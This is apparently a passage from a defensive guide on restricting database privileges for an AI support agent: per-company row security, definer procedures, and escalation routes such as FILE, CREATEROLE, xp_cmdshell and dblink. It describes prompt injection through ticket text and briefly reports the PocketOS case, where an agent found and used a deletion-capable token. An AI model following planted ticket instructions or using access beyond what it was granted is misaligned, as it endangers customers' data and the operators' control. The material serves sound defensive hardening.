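If the support desk uses PostgreSQL, it can create an account for each of the 200 companies. A script can do this when a company signs up, and also record the account in `agent_companies`. All 200 accounts belong to a role, `company_agents`, which has the grants on `customers`, `orders`, `tickets` and `ticket_replies`. With row security on for these tables, one policy on `customers` serves every company:

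```sql
CREATE POLICY own_company ON customers TO company_agents
  USING (company = (SELECT a.company FROM agent_companies AS a
                    WHERE a.account = current_user));

CREATE POLICY own_company ON orders TO company_agents
  USING (customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers));
```

The second policy doesn't need its own company check, because PostgreSQL runs policy conditions with the caller's permissions. The first policy therefore filters the inner query on `customers`, leaving only orders by the company's own people. `tickets` can use the same condition. `ticket_replies` can have one that looks up the ticket number in `tickets`, so the agent can reply only to that company's tickets.

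The accounts must be able to read `agent_companies`, which contains the names of all 200 clients. The table therefore needs its own policy that shows each account only its own row.

When an employee asks about ticket 4812, the tool server looks up the ticket author's company before the model receives any text, using a separate account that never runs the model's statements. It then logs in as that company's account and passes on the question. If the ticket's text misleads the model, the agent can access the records of Harbour's 200 people, including their orders and tickets, but not those of the other 39,800. It also has no grant on `integration_tokens`. In SQL Server, one account with a read-only session context can replace the 200 company accounts. In MySQL, the 200 accounts would read views filtered by `USER()`.

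This depends on knowing who wrote the ticket. A stranger using the web form might enter the name or email address of a Harbour employee. If the form attached the ticket to Harbour without checking, the tool server would open a session for Harbour, and the model could read the stranger's text while it had access to the data that the policies should protect. The tool server should therefore open a session for a company only when the support desk has verified that the author belongs to it, for example because the author was logged in. For any other ticket, it can use an account with no entry in `agent_companies`, which sees no customers. The policies would also hide the ticket's text from that account, so the tool server would have to pass the text to the model directly.

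Some legitimate questions, such as which clients sent the most tickets this week, need data from several companies. An agent in a session confined to one company would count only that company's tickets and might present the result as the answer. A separate account can handle these questions through a view that returns the number of tickets per company but not their text. The agent can then compare all 200 clients without reading anything an outsider wrote in a ticket.

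## Stored procedures and the rights they run with

The row policies keep `agent_harbour` away from other companies' tickets. But if the account has UPDATE on `tickets`, a statement without a WHERE clause can put every Harbour ticket on hold. The support desk can prevent this by withholding UPDATE and giving the agent a stored procedure that changes the status of one ticket per call.

### One task without rights on the tables

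This works because a procedure can run with its owner's rights, so the caller needs only permission to run it.

In Microsoft's *Tutorial* on ownership chains, a user has no rights on the purchase order tables and can read them only through one procedure. The procedure takes a product number and returns the order lines that haven't fully arrived, without any financial columns. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions with Stored Procedures in SQL Server* describes extending this to a whole database by removing all rights on the tables and granting EXECUTE on procedures instead.

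If a ticket misleads the model, the model can misuse a stored procedure only through the values it passes. Even an agent that writes its own queries can make its changes by calling stored procedures.

A procedure that runs with its definer's rights keeps those rights when a less trusted account calls it. According to MySQL, a procedure whose definer is an administrator "can perform powerful operations no matter who invokes it". If the procedure has a flaw, any account allowed to run it can exploit the flaw with the definer's rights, even an agent account whose own grants are narrow.

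### Procedures that build SQL from their arguments

Suppose a developer writes a procedure, `search_tickets`, that inserts a search word into the text of a query and then runs the result. This is dynamic SQL, meaning that the procedure assembles the statement as text while it runs, and it leaves the procedure open to SQL injection through the search word.

A parameterised call from the tool server doesn't prevent SQL injection in a procedure that builds queries from its arguments, because the value arrives safely and becomes code only inside the procedure. The result can be worse than with free-form SQL, because the injected code runs with the owner's rights instead of the agent account's. The model can cause this without intending an attack, by passing text from a ticket as the search term.

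Most procedures don't need dynamic SQL. A fixed statement can compare a column with a variable, which the database treats as a value. Tom Lane (2006), a PostgreSQL developer, advised on the project's mailing list against using EXECUTE, the command for dynamic SQL in PostgreSQL's procedural language, unless there is no alternative. He considered it much slower and much more vulnerable to security mistakes.

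When a procedure does need dynamic SQL, the developer should pass values separately from the SQL text, using the `USING` clause in PostgreSQL, the parameters of `sp_executesql` in SQL Server, or placeholders in MySQL prepared statements. A table or column name can't be a parameter, so Postgres Pro, a PostgreSQL company, teaches developers to insert names with the `format` function and its `%I` marker, which quotes them. The PostgreSQL manual covers these commands in its *Basic Statements* chapter.

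Quoting a table name keeps it from being run as SQL, but it doesn't limit which table the model can choose. If `search_tickets` accepted any table name, the model could pass `integration_tokens`, and the procedure would search that table as long as the procedure's owner could read it. The procedure should first check the name against a short fixed list of allowed tables.

### PostgreSQL's definer functions

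PostgreSQL functions and procedures run with the caller's rights unless the developer adds SECURITY DEFINER, which makes them run with the owner's. If a superuser creates a SECURITY DEFINER function and remains its owner, the function bypasses permission checks for every caller.

The names inside a function are a further weakness. If the code refers to `tickets` without a schema, the search path determines which table that is, and the caller normally controls the path. The function could then use a different table, or call a different function, with its owner's rights. PostgreSQL therefore recommends that every definer function set its own search path and leave out any schema in which untrusted users can create objects:

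```sql
SET search_path = admin, pg_temp
```

Here `admin` is the trusted schema, and `pg_temp` stands for the session's temporary tables. PostgreSQL searches temporary tables first unless the path lists them elsewhere, so a path that names only `admin` is still unsafe. In his reply to Albe's *Documentation fix for CREATE FUNCTION*, Lane explained why `pg_temp` should come last. PostgreSQL never looks for functions or operators among temporary objects, but it can still use a temporary table in place of the one the function was written to use. The agent account can create such a table unless an administrator has revoked its default right to create temporary tables.

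Since version 14, PostgreSQL has let developers write the body of an SQL function in a form that it parses when the function is created, not when it is called. This settles what the names in the body refer to, but Erki Eessaar pointed out that such a function may call other code that still depends on the search path. He recommends setting the path in these functions as well.

A later edit can remove these protections. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, `CREATE OR REPLACE FUNCTION` keeps the function's owner and grants but resets its other properties to what the new command specifies or implies. If a developer fixes a bug this way and repeats `SECURITY DEFINER` but forgets the `SET` line, the function runs with its owner's rights and no fixed search path. Dropping and recreating the function instead restores PUBLIC's default `EXECUTE` right, so the script has to revoke it again in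 the same transaction.

Stored code can also endanger the accounts that run it. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that functions, triggers and row-level security policies let users place code in the server that others may run unintentionally. According to the manual, the strongest protection is tight control over who can define objects. An agent account should therefore have no TRIGGER right on tables and no CREATE right on shared schemas, including `public` in an upgraded database.

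### Changes made by an account that can only read

An account with only SELECT can still change data in PostgreSQL, because a query can call a function. Suppose a developer at the support desk writes `close_stale_tickets()`, a definer function that closes every ticket inactive for 30 days and returns the number it closed. A support employee asks the agent how many stale tickets there are. The agent finds the function in the system catalogs and runs `SELECT close_stale_tickets();`, which returns the correct number but also closes those tickets. The account needs no write grant for this, only the right to call the function, which PostgreSQL gives to PUBLIC by default.

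PostgreSQL requires developers to classify a function with side effects as VOLATILE, but this is also the default, so the label doesn't separate functions that write from those that merely lack a label. An administrator can list the definer functions and procedures that the agent account may run, and read the code of each:

```sql
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure AS routine, r.rolname AS owner
FROM pg_proc AS p
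JOIN pg_roles AS r ON r.oid = p.proowner
WHERE p.prosecdef
  AND has_function_privilege('agent_harbour', p.oid, 'EXECUTE');
```

Any routine in this list with a superuser as its owner deserves attention first. On a replica, `close_stale_tickets()` would fail with an error.

MySQL functions can write to tables, but an account must be granted EXECUTE to call one. SQL Server doesn't let ordinary functions change tables, so a query can't change a table by calling one.

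### MySQL's definers

MySQL has the opposite default from PostgreSQL. Procedures, functions and views run with the definer's rights unless the developer writes `SQL SECURITY INVOKER`. The definer is the account that creates the object, unless a `DEFINER` clause names another. If a developer logged in as `root` creates a procedure with neither clause, the procedure runs as `root`.

An account needs the SET_ANY_DEFINER privilege to name another account as definer, and it also needs SYSTEM_USER if the named account has that privilege. An account with SET_ANY_DEFINER can write code that runs with another account's rights, so only administrators should have that privilege. MySQL's *Stored Routines and MySQL Privileges* states that the server gives the creator of a routine the rights to run, alter and drop it. The simplest rule is to withhold CREATE ROUTINE from agent accounts.

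The MySQL manual recommends using caller's rights when possible, so that only accounts with rights on the tables can use the procedure. For the support desk, this would mean giving the agent UPDATE on `tickets`, which the procedure is meant to avoid. An explicit definer with only the privileges the procedure needs, which the manual also recommends, is a better choice here.

The definer's privileges should be granted directly rather than through roles. By default, MySQL activates only the definer's default roles when a procedure runs. If an administrator turns on `activate_all_roles_on_login` for an unrelated reason, all of the definer's roles become active, and each procedure that runs under that account may gain rights.

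Problems also arise when a definer account is deleted, for example because the developer who wrote a procedure has left. A procedure or view with a missing definer fails with an error, and according to the manual, the privilege checks for a trigger in this state are undefined. The greater risk is that somebody later creates an account with the same name for another purpose, because the old procedure then runs with the new account's rights. MySQL now refuses to drop, rename or create an account if this would leave an object without a definer or make the account the definer of an orphaned object, but an administrator with the `ALLOW_NONEXISTENT_DEFINER` privilege gets only a warning. The `DEFINER` columns in the `INFORMATION_SCHEMA` tables for routines, views, triggers and events show which accounts are definers.

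Triggers and events (jobs that run on a schedule) always run with the definer's rights, and no grant controls who activates them. If the agent may insert rows into `ticket_replies`, its inserts also activate every insert trigger on that table, so a review of the account has to include the triggers.

### Ownership chaining in SQL Server

In SQL Server, procedures run as the caller by default, but if a procedure and a table have the same owner, SQL Server doesn't check the caller's permission on the table. This is called ownership chaining. Erland Sommarskog, in *Packaging Permissions in Stored Procedures*, demonstrates it with a user who has no rights on a table but can insert rows through a procedure. The call fails after he gives the table a different owner, and works again once he gives the procedure that owner too. He estimates that chaining is enough for at least 95% of stored procedures,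 since `dbo` owns everything in most databases.

Chaining doesn't change the caller's identity. The security policy shown earlier would still see `agent_harbour` inside the procedure and hide other companies' rows.

The rule covers statements that read or change rows and calls to other procedures. It doesn't cover `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which requires the much stronger ALTER permission, or lookups of a table's description. One of Sommarskog's procedures wrongly reports that a table doesn't exist, because the caller has no right to see its description.

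Chaining also does not apply to dynamic SQL, so SQL Server checks the caller's own permissions there. Developers often find this a nuisance, but Sommarskog defends it, because otherwise one procedure open to SQL injection would expose every table in the database to anyone who could run it.

A new procedure belongs to the owner of its schema, not to the person who wrote it. With ownership chaining, an account that can create and run procedures in a schema owned by `dbo` can write to tables that it may otherwise only read. Sommarskog suggests making the developers' role the owner of their schema, which breaks the chain, though he would rather give developers a copy of the database. An agent account should not have the CREATE PROCEDURE permission at all.

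### EXECUTE AS and module signing

Some procedures need rights that chaining doesn't provide. The EXECUTE AS clause makes a procedure run as another user, such as its owner or a user named in the clause. According to Microsoft's *EXECUTE AS clause (Transact-SQL)*, the procedure's creator must have the IMPERSONATE permission on that user, and that user should have only the privileges the procedure requires.

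The drawback is that the caller's identity changes too. `USER_NAME()` returns the substitute's name, which the earlier security policy's function doesn't list, so the policy would hide every row. A policy that reads `SESSION_CONTEXT` would keep working. Columns that record who made a change would show the substitute instead of `agent_harbour`. According to Microsoft's *Customizing Permissions with Impersonation in SQL Server*, the switch also applies to any procedures and triggers that the first procedure sets off.

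Module signing avoids these effects. An administrator creates a certificate, signs the procedure with it, creates a database user from the certificate and grants that user the missing permission. Nobody can impersonate this user. Microsoft's *Module Signing (Database Engine)* explains that SQL Server adds the certificate's permissions to the caller's during the call and then removes them. The caller's identity doesn't change, and Microsoft's *Tutorial* on signing recommends the method for auditing because a trace can find the original caller.

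The permissions added by signing a procedure apply to dynamic SQL inside it, but not to other procedures or triggers that developers have written. Microsoft's *ADD SIGNATURE (Transact-SQL)* describes a countersignature for cases where a second procedure also needs them. Sommarskog signs a deliberately flawed search procedure with a certificate whose only permission is SELECT on one table. An attacker could use the flaw to see more of that table, which may be bad enough, but could not see any other table.

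Any change to a signed procedure removes the signature, so the procedure has to be signed again. This also prevents somebody without the certificate's private key from rewriting the procedure and keeping its extra rights, as Microsoft's *Signing Stored Procedures in SQL Server* notes. Sommarskog automates the re-signing with a script that creates a new certificate for each procedure, with a random password that nobody has to keep. A DENY on the caller still overrides the certificate's grant.

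### Setting a ticket's status

For the support desk's PostgreSQL database, a superuser first creates a role that nobody can log in to. The role will own the procedure and has only the rights that the procedure needs:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_writer NOLOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, customer_id, status), UPDATE (status)
  ON public.tickets TO ticket_writer;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, company) ON public.customers TO ticket_writer;
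GRANT SELECT ON public.agent_companies TO ticket_writer;

CREATE POLICY writer ON public.tickets TO ticket_writer USING (true);
CREATE POLICY writer ON public.customers TO ticket_writer USING (true);
CREATE POLICY writer ON public.agent_companies TO ticket_writer USING (true);
```

The three policies are necessary because row-level security would otherwise hide every row from `ticket_writer`. They let it see all companies, so the procedure has to check the company itself:

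```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE PROCEDURE public.set_ticket_status(p_ticket bigint, p_status text)
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  IF p_status IS NULL OR p_status NOT IN ('open', 'waiting') THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'status must be open or waiting';
  END IF;

  UPDATE public.tickets AS t
  SET status = p_status
  FROM public.customers AS c
  JOIN public.agent_companies AS a ON a.company = c.company
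  WHERE t.ticket_id = p_ticket
    AND t.status IN ('open', 'waiting')
    AND c.customer_id = t.customer_id
    AND a.account = session_user;

  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'no ticket that this account can change';
  END IF;
END;
$$;

REVOKE ALL ON PROCEDURE public.set_ticket_status(bigint, text) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE public.set_ticket_status(bigint, text)
  TO company_agents;
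ALTER PROCEDURE public.set_ticket_status(bigint, text)
  OWNER TO ticket_writer;

COMMIT;
```

| Line | What would happen without it |
|---|---|
| `SECURITY DEFINER` | The agent accounts would need UPDATE on `tickets` themselves |
| `SET search_path`, and `public.` before each table | A temporary table or another schema's function could replace the intended one |
| `p_status IS NULL OR ...` | The model could close a ticket or store any text as its status; a null would slip past the list of allowed values |
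| `t.status IN (...)` | The model could reopen a closed ticket |
| `a.account = session_user` | The agent could change any company's tickets |
| `IF NOT FOUND` | The model would take an update that changed nothing for a success |
| `REVOKE` and `GRANT` | Every account in the database could run the procedure |
| `OWNER TO ticket_writer` | The procedure would run with the superuser's rights |
| `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` around the script | Other accounts could run the procedure before the script revoked their access |

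The condition uses `session_user`, the account that logged in, because `current_user` inside a definer procedure returns the owner. This works when each company has its own login. If the tool server used a shared login and then switched roles, `session_user` would return the shared login, and the procedure would change no tickets.

The last error message is the same whether the ticket is closed, belongs to another company or doesn't exist, so the agent can't use it to discover other companies' ticket numbers. The `company_agents` role now needs only SELECT on `tickets`. A misled model could still put Harbour's tickets on hold, but it would need a separate call for each, and the tool server can count and limit those calls.

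In MySQL, the developer would write `DEFINER = 'ticket_writer'@'localhost'` and compare the account with `USER()`, as in the filtered view. MySQL has no search path, but a temporary table hides a permanent one of the same name, so the agent account should not have the CREATE TEMPORARY TABLES privilege on that database.

In SQL Server, the procedure needs neither `EXECUTE AS` nor a signature, because `dbo` owns both the procedure and the tables. It can read the company from `SESSION_CONTEXT`, and the security policy also filters the rows. Table names in the procedure are less of a risk because SQL Server resolves them as the procedure's owner would, and the `#` at the start of a temporary table's name distinguishes it from a permanent table.

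### A review checklist

An administrator can go through these points before giving an agent account EXECUTE on a procedure, and again after each change to it.

| Manual page | What to check |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, *CREATE FUNCTION* | Each definer function sets `search_path` with `pg_temp` last; PUBLIC has no EXECUTE right; the owner is a role with few rights |
| PostgreSQL, *Function Security* | The agent account can't create functions, triggers or policies that others might run |
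| PostgreSQL, *Basic Statements* | Dynamic SQL passes values through USING and takes names only from a fixed list |
| MySQL, *Stored Object Access Control* | Every definer exists and has only the rights it needs; only administrators have SET_ANY_DEFINER; triggers on tables the agent can write to are harmless |
| MySQL, *Stored Routines and MySQL Privileges* | The agent account has neither CREATE ROUTINE nor ALTER ROUTINE |
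| Microsoft, *EXECUTE AS clause (Transact-SQL)* | The procedure and its tables have the same owner, or the clause names a user with few rights |
| Microsoft, *ADD SIGNATURE (Transact-SQL)* | The signature is still present after the latest change |
| Microsoft, *Managing Permissions with Stored Procedures in SQL Server* | The account has no direct rights on the tables behind the procedure; any dynamic SQL uses parameters |

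## Privileges that reach past the tables

An administrator can see from the grants that the role that owns `set_ticket_status` can update one column of one table. Other privileges are harder to judge because they don't belong to any table. MySQL's FILE covers files on the server and PostgreSQL's CREATEROLE covers accounts, but according to the manuals, both can give an account far more control than their names suggest. Security engineers call a route from a limited privilege to wider control an escalation path.

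A new account has no privileges of this kind in any of the three systems. It gets them when somebody grants them for a particular job or adds it to a role that has them. An agent also has them if its tool server logs in as an administrator. This is an easy mistake in a first experiment, because installing PostgreSQL creates a superuser, normally named `postgres`, and installing MySQL creates `root`, so developers already have those logins.

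### Rights that a person would never use

People leave most of their excess privileges unused. A support employee whose account has the FILE privilege will probably never learn what it does, so an administrator who finds the grant may put off removing it.

A language model has probably seen the MySQL and PostgreSQL manuals in training, and it can look up the account's rights with an ordinary query. In PostgreSQL, every role can read the catalogs that record role membership. The model may then use a forgotten right because it follows a planted instruction, or because its ordinary grants didn't let it finish a task. Something like the latter happened at PocketOS, where a token that could delete storage did no harm until an agent that needed a credential found it.

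The SQLite tests by Wang and colleagues can't measure how often agents try to read server files or create accounts, but an administrator can decide whether to grant those privileges without that figure. Narrowing an agent's read access prevents it from answering some questions, but no question about tickets or orders requires a file on the server or a new account, so removing these privileges doesn't affect the support desk's work.

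### Files and programs on the server

A database server runs under an operating system account that can open the files holding the tables. A statement that makes the server open files or start programs acts with that account's rights, so table grants and row-level security don't apply to it.

Paquier (2018), in *Postgres 11 highlight*, describes three PostgreSQL roles that version 11 introduced for this kind of work, which had previously required a superuser:

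- `pg_read_server_files` lets its members read any file that the database server can read.
- `pg_write_server_files` lets them write files wherever the server can.
- `pg_execute_server_program` lets them run programs as the operating system user that runs the database.

According to the PostgreSQL documentation, these three roles bypass all database-level permission checks on files and "could be used to gain superuser-level access". By default, only superusers have these abilities. No separate setting turns them off, so the administrator has to make sure that the agent's account does not belong to any of the roles, directly or through another role.

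Administrators usually grant these privileges so that an account can load or export data. If an employee wants the agent to import a spreadsheet of new customers, the tool server can send the contents over its own database connection. The file then doesn't have to be on the database server, and the account needs only INSERT on the table.

MySQL's equivalent is the FILE privilege. According to MySQL, an account that has it can read any file the server can read, including every file in every database's directory. The account can also create files wherever the server can write, but it can't overwrite existing ones. FILE is a global privilege, so a grant on `support.*` can't include it, but a grant of ALL on `*.*` does.

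Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* recommends using the `secure_file_priv` setting to limit FILE to one directory. If the value is NULL, the server blocks all file imports and exports, and if it is empty, there is no limit. The default depends on the installation package, so the administrator should check the value. The setting is a second safeguard, since an agent account shouldn't have FILE.

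SQL Server's `xp_cmdshell` procedure runs operating system commands. According to Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell (Transact-SQL)*, the process it starts has the same rights as the SQL Server service account. A server option with the same name controls the procedure and is off on new installations. Microsoft advises leaving the option off and not using the procedure in new code. If an old application can't do without the procedure, the administrator should turn the option on only while the task runs.

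A server set up years ago may still have the option on, so it is worth checking. The ALTER SETTINGS permission lets an account change server options, including this one, so it should stay with administrators. The agent account also shouldn't belong to the `bulkadmin` role, whose members can import files. When an account logs in with a SQL Server password, the server reads those files with its service account's rights.

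### Creating and changing accounts in PostgreSQL

Before PostgreSQL 16, a role with CREATEROLE could change almost any account that wasn't a superuser and create accounts with rights it didn't have itself. The *CREATE ROLE* page of the manual at that time therefore told administrators to regard such roles as "almost-superuser-roles".

Under the newer rule, a role with CREATEROLE can alter another role, or add members to it, only if it has the ADMIN option on that role, which it gets automatically for roles it creates (Haas, 2023, *Restrict the privileges of CREATEROLE users*, the commit message for the change). According to the PostgreSQL 16 release notes, the role can also set the REPLICATION and BYPASSRLS attributes on others only if it has them itself. CREATEROLE has never allowed a role to create superusers.

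CREATEROLE is still too strong for an agent account. A role that creates another doesn't automatically have the new role's rights, but it can give them to itself. PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes* therefore describes the default as "a safeguard against accidents, not a security feature". At the support desk, a script creates an account for each of the 200 client companies, so its login has the ADMIN option on all 200 accounts and could obtain the rights of any of them. The tool server must never run the model's statements under that login.

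Servers running version 14 or 15 follow the old rule, and the project still supports version 15. Administrators should treat CREATEROLE on these servers as equivalent to superuser status. They should also be careful with the manual's page on predefined roles, which still stated after the change that roles with CREATEROLE could grant the file and program roles. The mailing-list thread *roles that have the CREATEROLE privilege can no longer GRANT predefined roles*, archived on Hackorum, proposes a correction, since the granting role now also needs the ADMIN option on the predefined role.

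CREATEROLE and the other powerful role attributes are off by default. REPLICATION lets a role connect as a replica does and copy the server's data regardless of table grants. PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE* describes a role with this attribute as "very highly privileged". An agent that reads from a replica doesn't need REPLICATION, because it connects to the replica as an ordinary client.

### Creating and changing accounts in MySQL

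MySQL divides control over accounts among several privileges, and its manual has a separate warning for most of them.

GRANT OPTION lets an account give its own privileges to others. According to MySQL, two accounts with different privileges can use it to combine them. This would undo the common precaution of splitting access between agent accounts. Suppose the support desk has one agent account that reads `tickets` and another that reads `orders` but never sees text from outsiders. With GRANT OPTION, the first account could give the second access to `tickets`, which contains such text. When an administrator grants this option at some level, such as a database, it covers every privilege the account has there, including any it receives later.

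The CREATE USER privilege lets its holder create, alter, rename and drop accounts and revoke all their privileges. However, only an account with the SYSTEM_USER privilege can modify another account that has it. The narrower CREATE ROLE and DROP ROLE privileges allow only creating and dropping roles. PROXY lets one user take on the identity of another.

Write access to the `mysql` system schema gives control over every account because its tables store passwords and grants. The manual warns that someone with this access can change passwords and add privileges, even for accounts that have SYSTEM_USER. It advises against granting regular accounts any privileges on this schema. Oracle explains that the account-management statements update these tables, so nobody needs to edit them by hand in normal work. Write privileges granted on `*.*` extend to this schema, just as SELECT does.

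The manual warns that an account with ALTER can subvert the privilege system by renaming tables, because table grants are tied to table names. An agent that only answers questions and updates tickets does not need ALTER.

SUPER once covered most administrative work on a MySQL server. It is now deprecated, and MySQL has split it into narrower privileges, such as ROLE_ADMIN for granting roles, SYSTEM_VARIABLES_ADMIN for changing server settings and CONNECTION_ADMIN for controlling client connections. The split helps administrators who want to delegate one task. For an agent account, it mainly means the administrator has more privileges to check for, because several of the new ones are still very strong. For example, an account with CONNECTION_ADMIN can write even when the server's `read_only` setting is on, so that setting alone would not protect a MySQL replica from it.

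Granting ALL on `*.*` gives an account all the narrower privileges that exist on the server at the time. If an administrator later installs a component that adds a new privilege, the account doesn't receive it automatically.

### Creating and changing accounts in SQL Server

Members of SQL Server's `securityadmin` role manage logins and their permissions, and they can assign most server permissions. Microsoft tells administrators to treat the role as equivalent to `sysadmin`, the role for administrators of the whole server. Since SQL Server 2022, people who only need to create and change logins can use a narrower role, `##MS_LoginManager##`.

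CONTROL SERVER includes every other permission on the server. The main difference from `sysadmin` membership is that a DENY still applies, which is not enough protection for an agent account. Microsoft warns that members of the database role `db_securityadmin` can potentially raise their own privileges.

An account with IMPERSONATE on a login or user can act as that login or user and do everything it can do. A developer may need this permission to write a procedure with an EXECUTE AS clause, but an agent account never needs it to call the procedure.

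The TRUSTWORTHY database setting controls whether the rest of the server trusts a database, including any procedures in it that impersonate users. When TRUSTWORTHY is off, impersonation generally applies only inside the database where it happens. The setting is off by default in all databases except the system database `msdb`, and Microsoft recommends leaving it off. Developers sometimes turn it on to fix a procedure that fails when it refers to another database. Signing the procedure with a certificate also fixes this, without extending trust to everything else in the database.

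### Other people's sessions

Some privileges let an account see or interrupt the work of other accounts. An administrator might grant one to an agent that investigates slow queries, because the request seems reasonable for that job.

MySQL's PROCESS privilege lets an account see the statements that all accounts are currently running. The manual warns that these appear as plain text and may include statements that set passwords. PostgreSQL's `pg_monitor` role gives access to statistics and settings that normally only superusers can see, and `pg_signal_backend` lets its members cancel other users' queries or end their sessions, except those of superusers. In SQL Server, VIEW SERVER STATE lets an account see the activity of other sessions. MySQL's SHUTDOWN lets an account stop the server.

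An agent that tunes queries may need some of this information. It should have a separate account with no access to the support desk's tables, and it should preferably read the statistics through a view that omits the text of other people's SQL statements. That text can contain customers' data or, if a web form puts values directly into its SQL, words that an outsider typed.

### Other databases and other servers

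A PostgreSQL session works inside a single database, so a query needs an extension to read from another one. The two usual choices are dblink and postgres_fdw, a foreign data wrapper that makes remote tables look like local ones. Neither is available until an administrator installs it.

With postgres_fdw, the administrator stores a user mapping that specifies which remote account each local account uses. The remote server then checks the remote account's rights. If the support desk connected its database to the payroll system with a payroll administrator's password, the agent's narrow grants in the support database would not limit what it could read in the payroll system. The remote account therefore needs to be restricted as carefully as the agent account. The local account also needs USAGE on the foreign server, which only the server's owner has by default.

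Both extensions also guard against a second problem, which is that the local server may be able to log in elsewhere without a password, such as through its operating system identity. Dunstan explains in *Superuser can permit passwordless connections on postgres_fdw* that ordinary accounts must supply a password so that they can't borrow the identity of the user running PostgreSQL. According to PostgreSQL, a superuser can lift this rule for one user mapping with the option `password_required`, which should stay at its default for an agent.

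The dblink function `dblink_connect_u` lets ordinary accounts connect without that restriction. PostgreSQL's page on the function warns that this can lead to impersonation and privilege escalation, because the remote session appears to come from the user that runs the local server. Postgres Pro notes that PUBLIC has no right to call the function when it is installed, and an administrator should leave it that way.

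Before version 19, PostgreSQL's read-only restriction also applied only to the local server, so a read-only transaction could still change remote rows through postgres_fdw, according to PostgreSQL. Version 19 passes the read-only status to the remote session. On older versions, only withholding write grants from the remote account prevents such changes.

Bugs are another reason to avoid these extensions. PostgreSQL reported that its November 2026 update for all supported versions fixed 52 vulnerabilities. One of them, in dblink and in subscriptions (which copy data from another server), affected files on the server. Administrators should install such updates promptly and leave dblink out of any database that an agent uses.

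In SQL Server, a linked server is a connection to another server. By default, a local login connects to the remote server with its own credentials, but an administrator can map it to a fixed remote login. An account doesn't need a separate grant to use a linked server, so its access to the remote server depends on these mappings. A mapping that covers all local logins also covers the agent's, even if someone created the mapping before the agent existed. The administrator should either remove such mappings or give the agent a separate one to a remote login with very few rights.

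Databases on the same SQL Server instance are normally separate, but cross-database ownership chaining relaxes part of this separation by extending ownership chaining to procedures and tables in different databases. The caller still needs access to the second database. The server option for this is off by default, and Microsoft doesn't recommend turning it on unless all the databases on the server must take part. An administrator can turn on chaining for particular databases, but many databases have the same administrator login as their owner, so the effect can be wider than intended.

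In MySQL, a statement can refer to any database on the same server if the account has grants on that database, so no setting of this kind exists. MySQL's FEDERATED storage engine, which is off by default, gives access to tables on a remote server.

### What managed cloud services remove and rename

Haas writes in *Surviving Without a Superuser* that a PostgreSQL superuser can always take over the operating system account under which the server runs. A hosting company that gave its customers superuser status would therefore give them control of that account on its own machine. Customers still want to create roles and change permissions, and LWN's *Haas* describes this conflict as a reason for separating those powers from control of the operating system account.

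Managed PostgreSQL services keep superuser status for themselves and give the customer's administrator a weaker role. This role is `rds_superuser` on Amazon RDS, `cloudsqlsuperuser` on Google Cloud SQL, and `azure_pg_admin` on Azure Database for PostgreSQL. None of these is a PostgreSQL superuser, despite the first two names. The services also generally withhold PostgreSQL's three roles for accessing server files and running server programs. Amazon RDS for MySQL withholds FILE and SUPER, and Azure SQL Database has no `xp_cmdshell`.

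This removes much of the risk from file and program privileges, but less of the risk from other privileges. The customer's administrative role can still create accounts, grant rights, and install extensions from the provider's list, which usually includes dblink and postgres_fdw. It is also the login the customer receives with a new database, so a developer may well use it to connect the agent.

Some managed database services add ways to export data. MySQL's EXPORT_QUERY_RESULTS privilege, available only in Oracle's managed service HeatWave, lets an account export query results to cloud storage. Amazon offers an extension for its PostgreSQL service that exports data to its S3 storage. Either one would give an agent that reads strangers' text a way to send private data elsewhere, the last element of Willison's "lethal trifecta".

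A search for only SUPERUSER accounts will also miss these renamed roles, so the review should include the provider's own list of special roles. Supabase's `service_role`, which exposed the secrets in the demonstration, similarly has a name that doesn't reveal how much the account can do.

### Privileges that an agent account should never hold

Checking that an account has nothing beyond a short expected list is easier than recognising every dangerous entry. In PostgreSQL, this query lists all the roles to which an account belongs, including indirect memberships and those that it doesn't inherit:

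```sql
SELECT r.rolname
FROM pg_roles AS r
WHERE pg_has_role('agent_harbour', r.oid, 'MEMBER')
  AND r.rolname <> 'agent_harbour';
```

For the support desk, the result should be a single row, `company_agents`. In `pg_roles`, the columns for superuser status, role creation, database creation, replication and bypassing row-level security should be false for both roles.

In MySQL, `USER_PRIVILEGES` should show only USAGE for the agent account, meaning it has no global privileges, and `mysql.global_grants` should have no row for it. Each of the account's roles needs the same check. In SQL Server, the account should have no rows in `sys.server_role_members` and normally only the permission to connect in `sys.server_permissions`.

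The last rows for PostgreSQL and SQL Server in the table below cover extensions, settings and connections that can widen an account's access without a grant to the account itself.

| System | An agent account should never have | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | SUPERUSER, CREATEROLE, CREATEDB, REPLICATION, BYPASSRLS | `pg_roles` |
| PostgreSQL | Membership in `pg_read_server_files`, `pg_write_server_files`, `pg_execute_server_program`, `pg_write_all_data`, `pg_signal_backend` or `pg_create_subscription` | `pg_auth_members` |
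| PostgreSQL | Table rights that it can pass on to others | `information_schema.table_privileges`, column `is_grantable` |
| PostgreSQL | Access to dblink or to a foreign server | `pg_extension`, `pg_foreign_server`, `pg_user_mappings` |
| MySQL | FILE, CREATE USER, PROCESS, SHUTDOWN, SUPER, REPLICATION SLAVE | `INFORMATION_SCHEMA.USER_PRIVILEGES` |
| MySQL | ROLE_ADMIN, SYSTEM_VARIABLES_ADMIN, CONNECTION_ADMIN, SET_ANY_DEFINER, SYSTEM_USER or other administrative privileges split from SUPER | `mysql.global_grants` |
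| MySQL | Any right on the `mysql` schema, or GRANT OPTION at any level | `SCHEMA_PRIVILEGES` and `TABLE_PRIVILEGES` in `INFORMATION_SCHEMA`; for GRANT OPTION, their `IS_GRANTABLE` column |
| MySQL | PROXY, or a role that holds any privilege listed here | `mysql.proxies_priv`, `mysql.role_edges` |
| SQL Server | Membership in `sysadmin`, `securityadmin`, `serveradmin` or `bulkadmin` | `sys.server_role_members` |
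| SQL Server | CONTROL SERVER, ALTER SETTINGS, ALTER ANY LOGIN, or IMPERSONATE on any login | `sys.server_permissions` |
| SQL Server | Membership in `db_owner` or `db_securityadmin` | `sys.database_role_members` |
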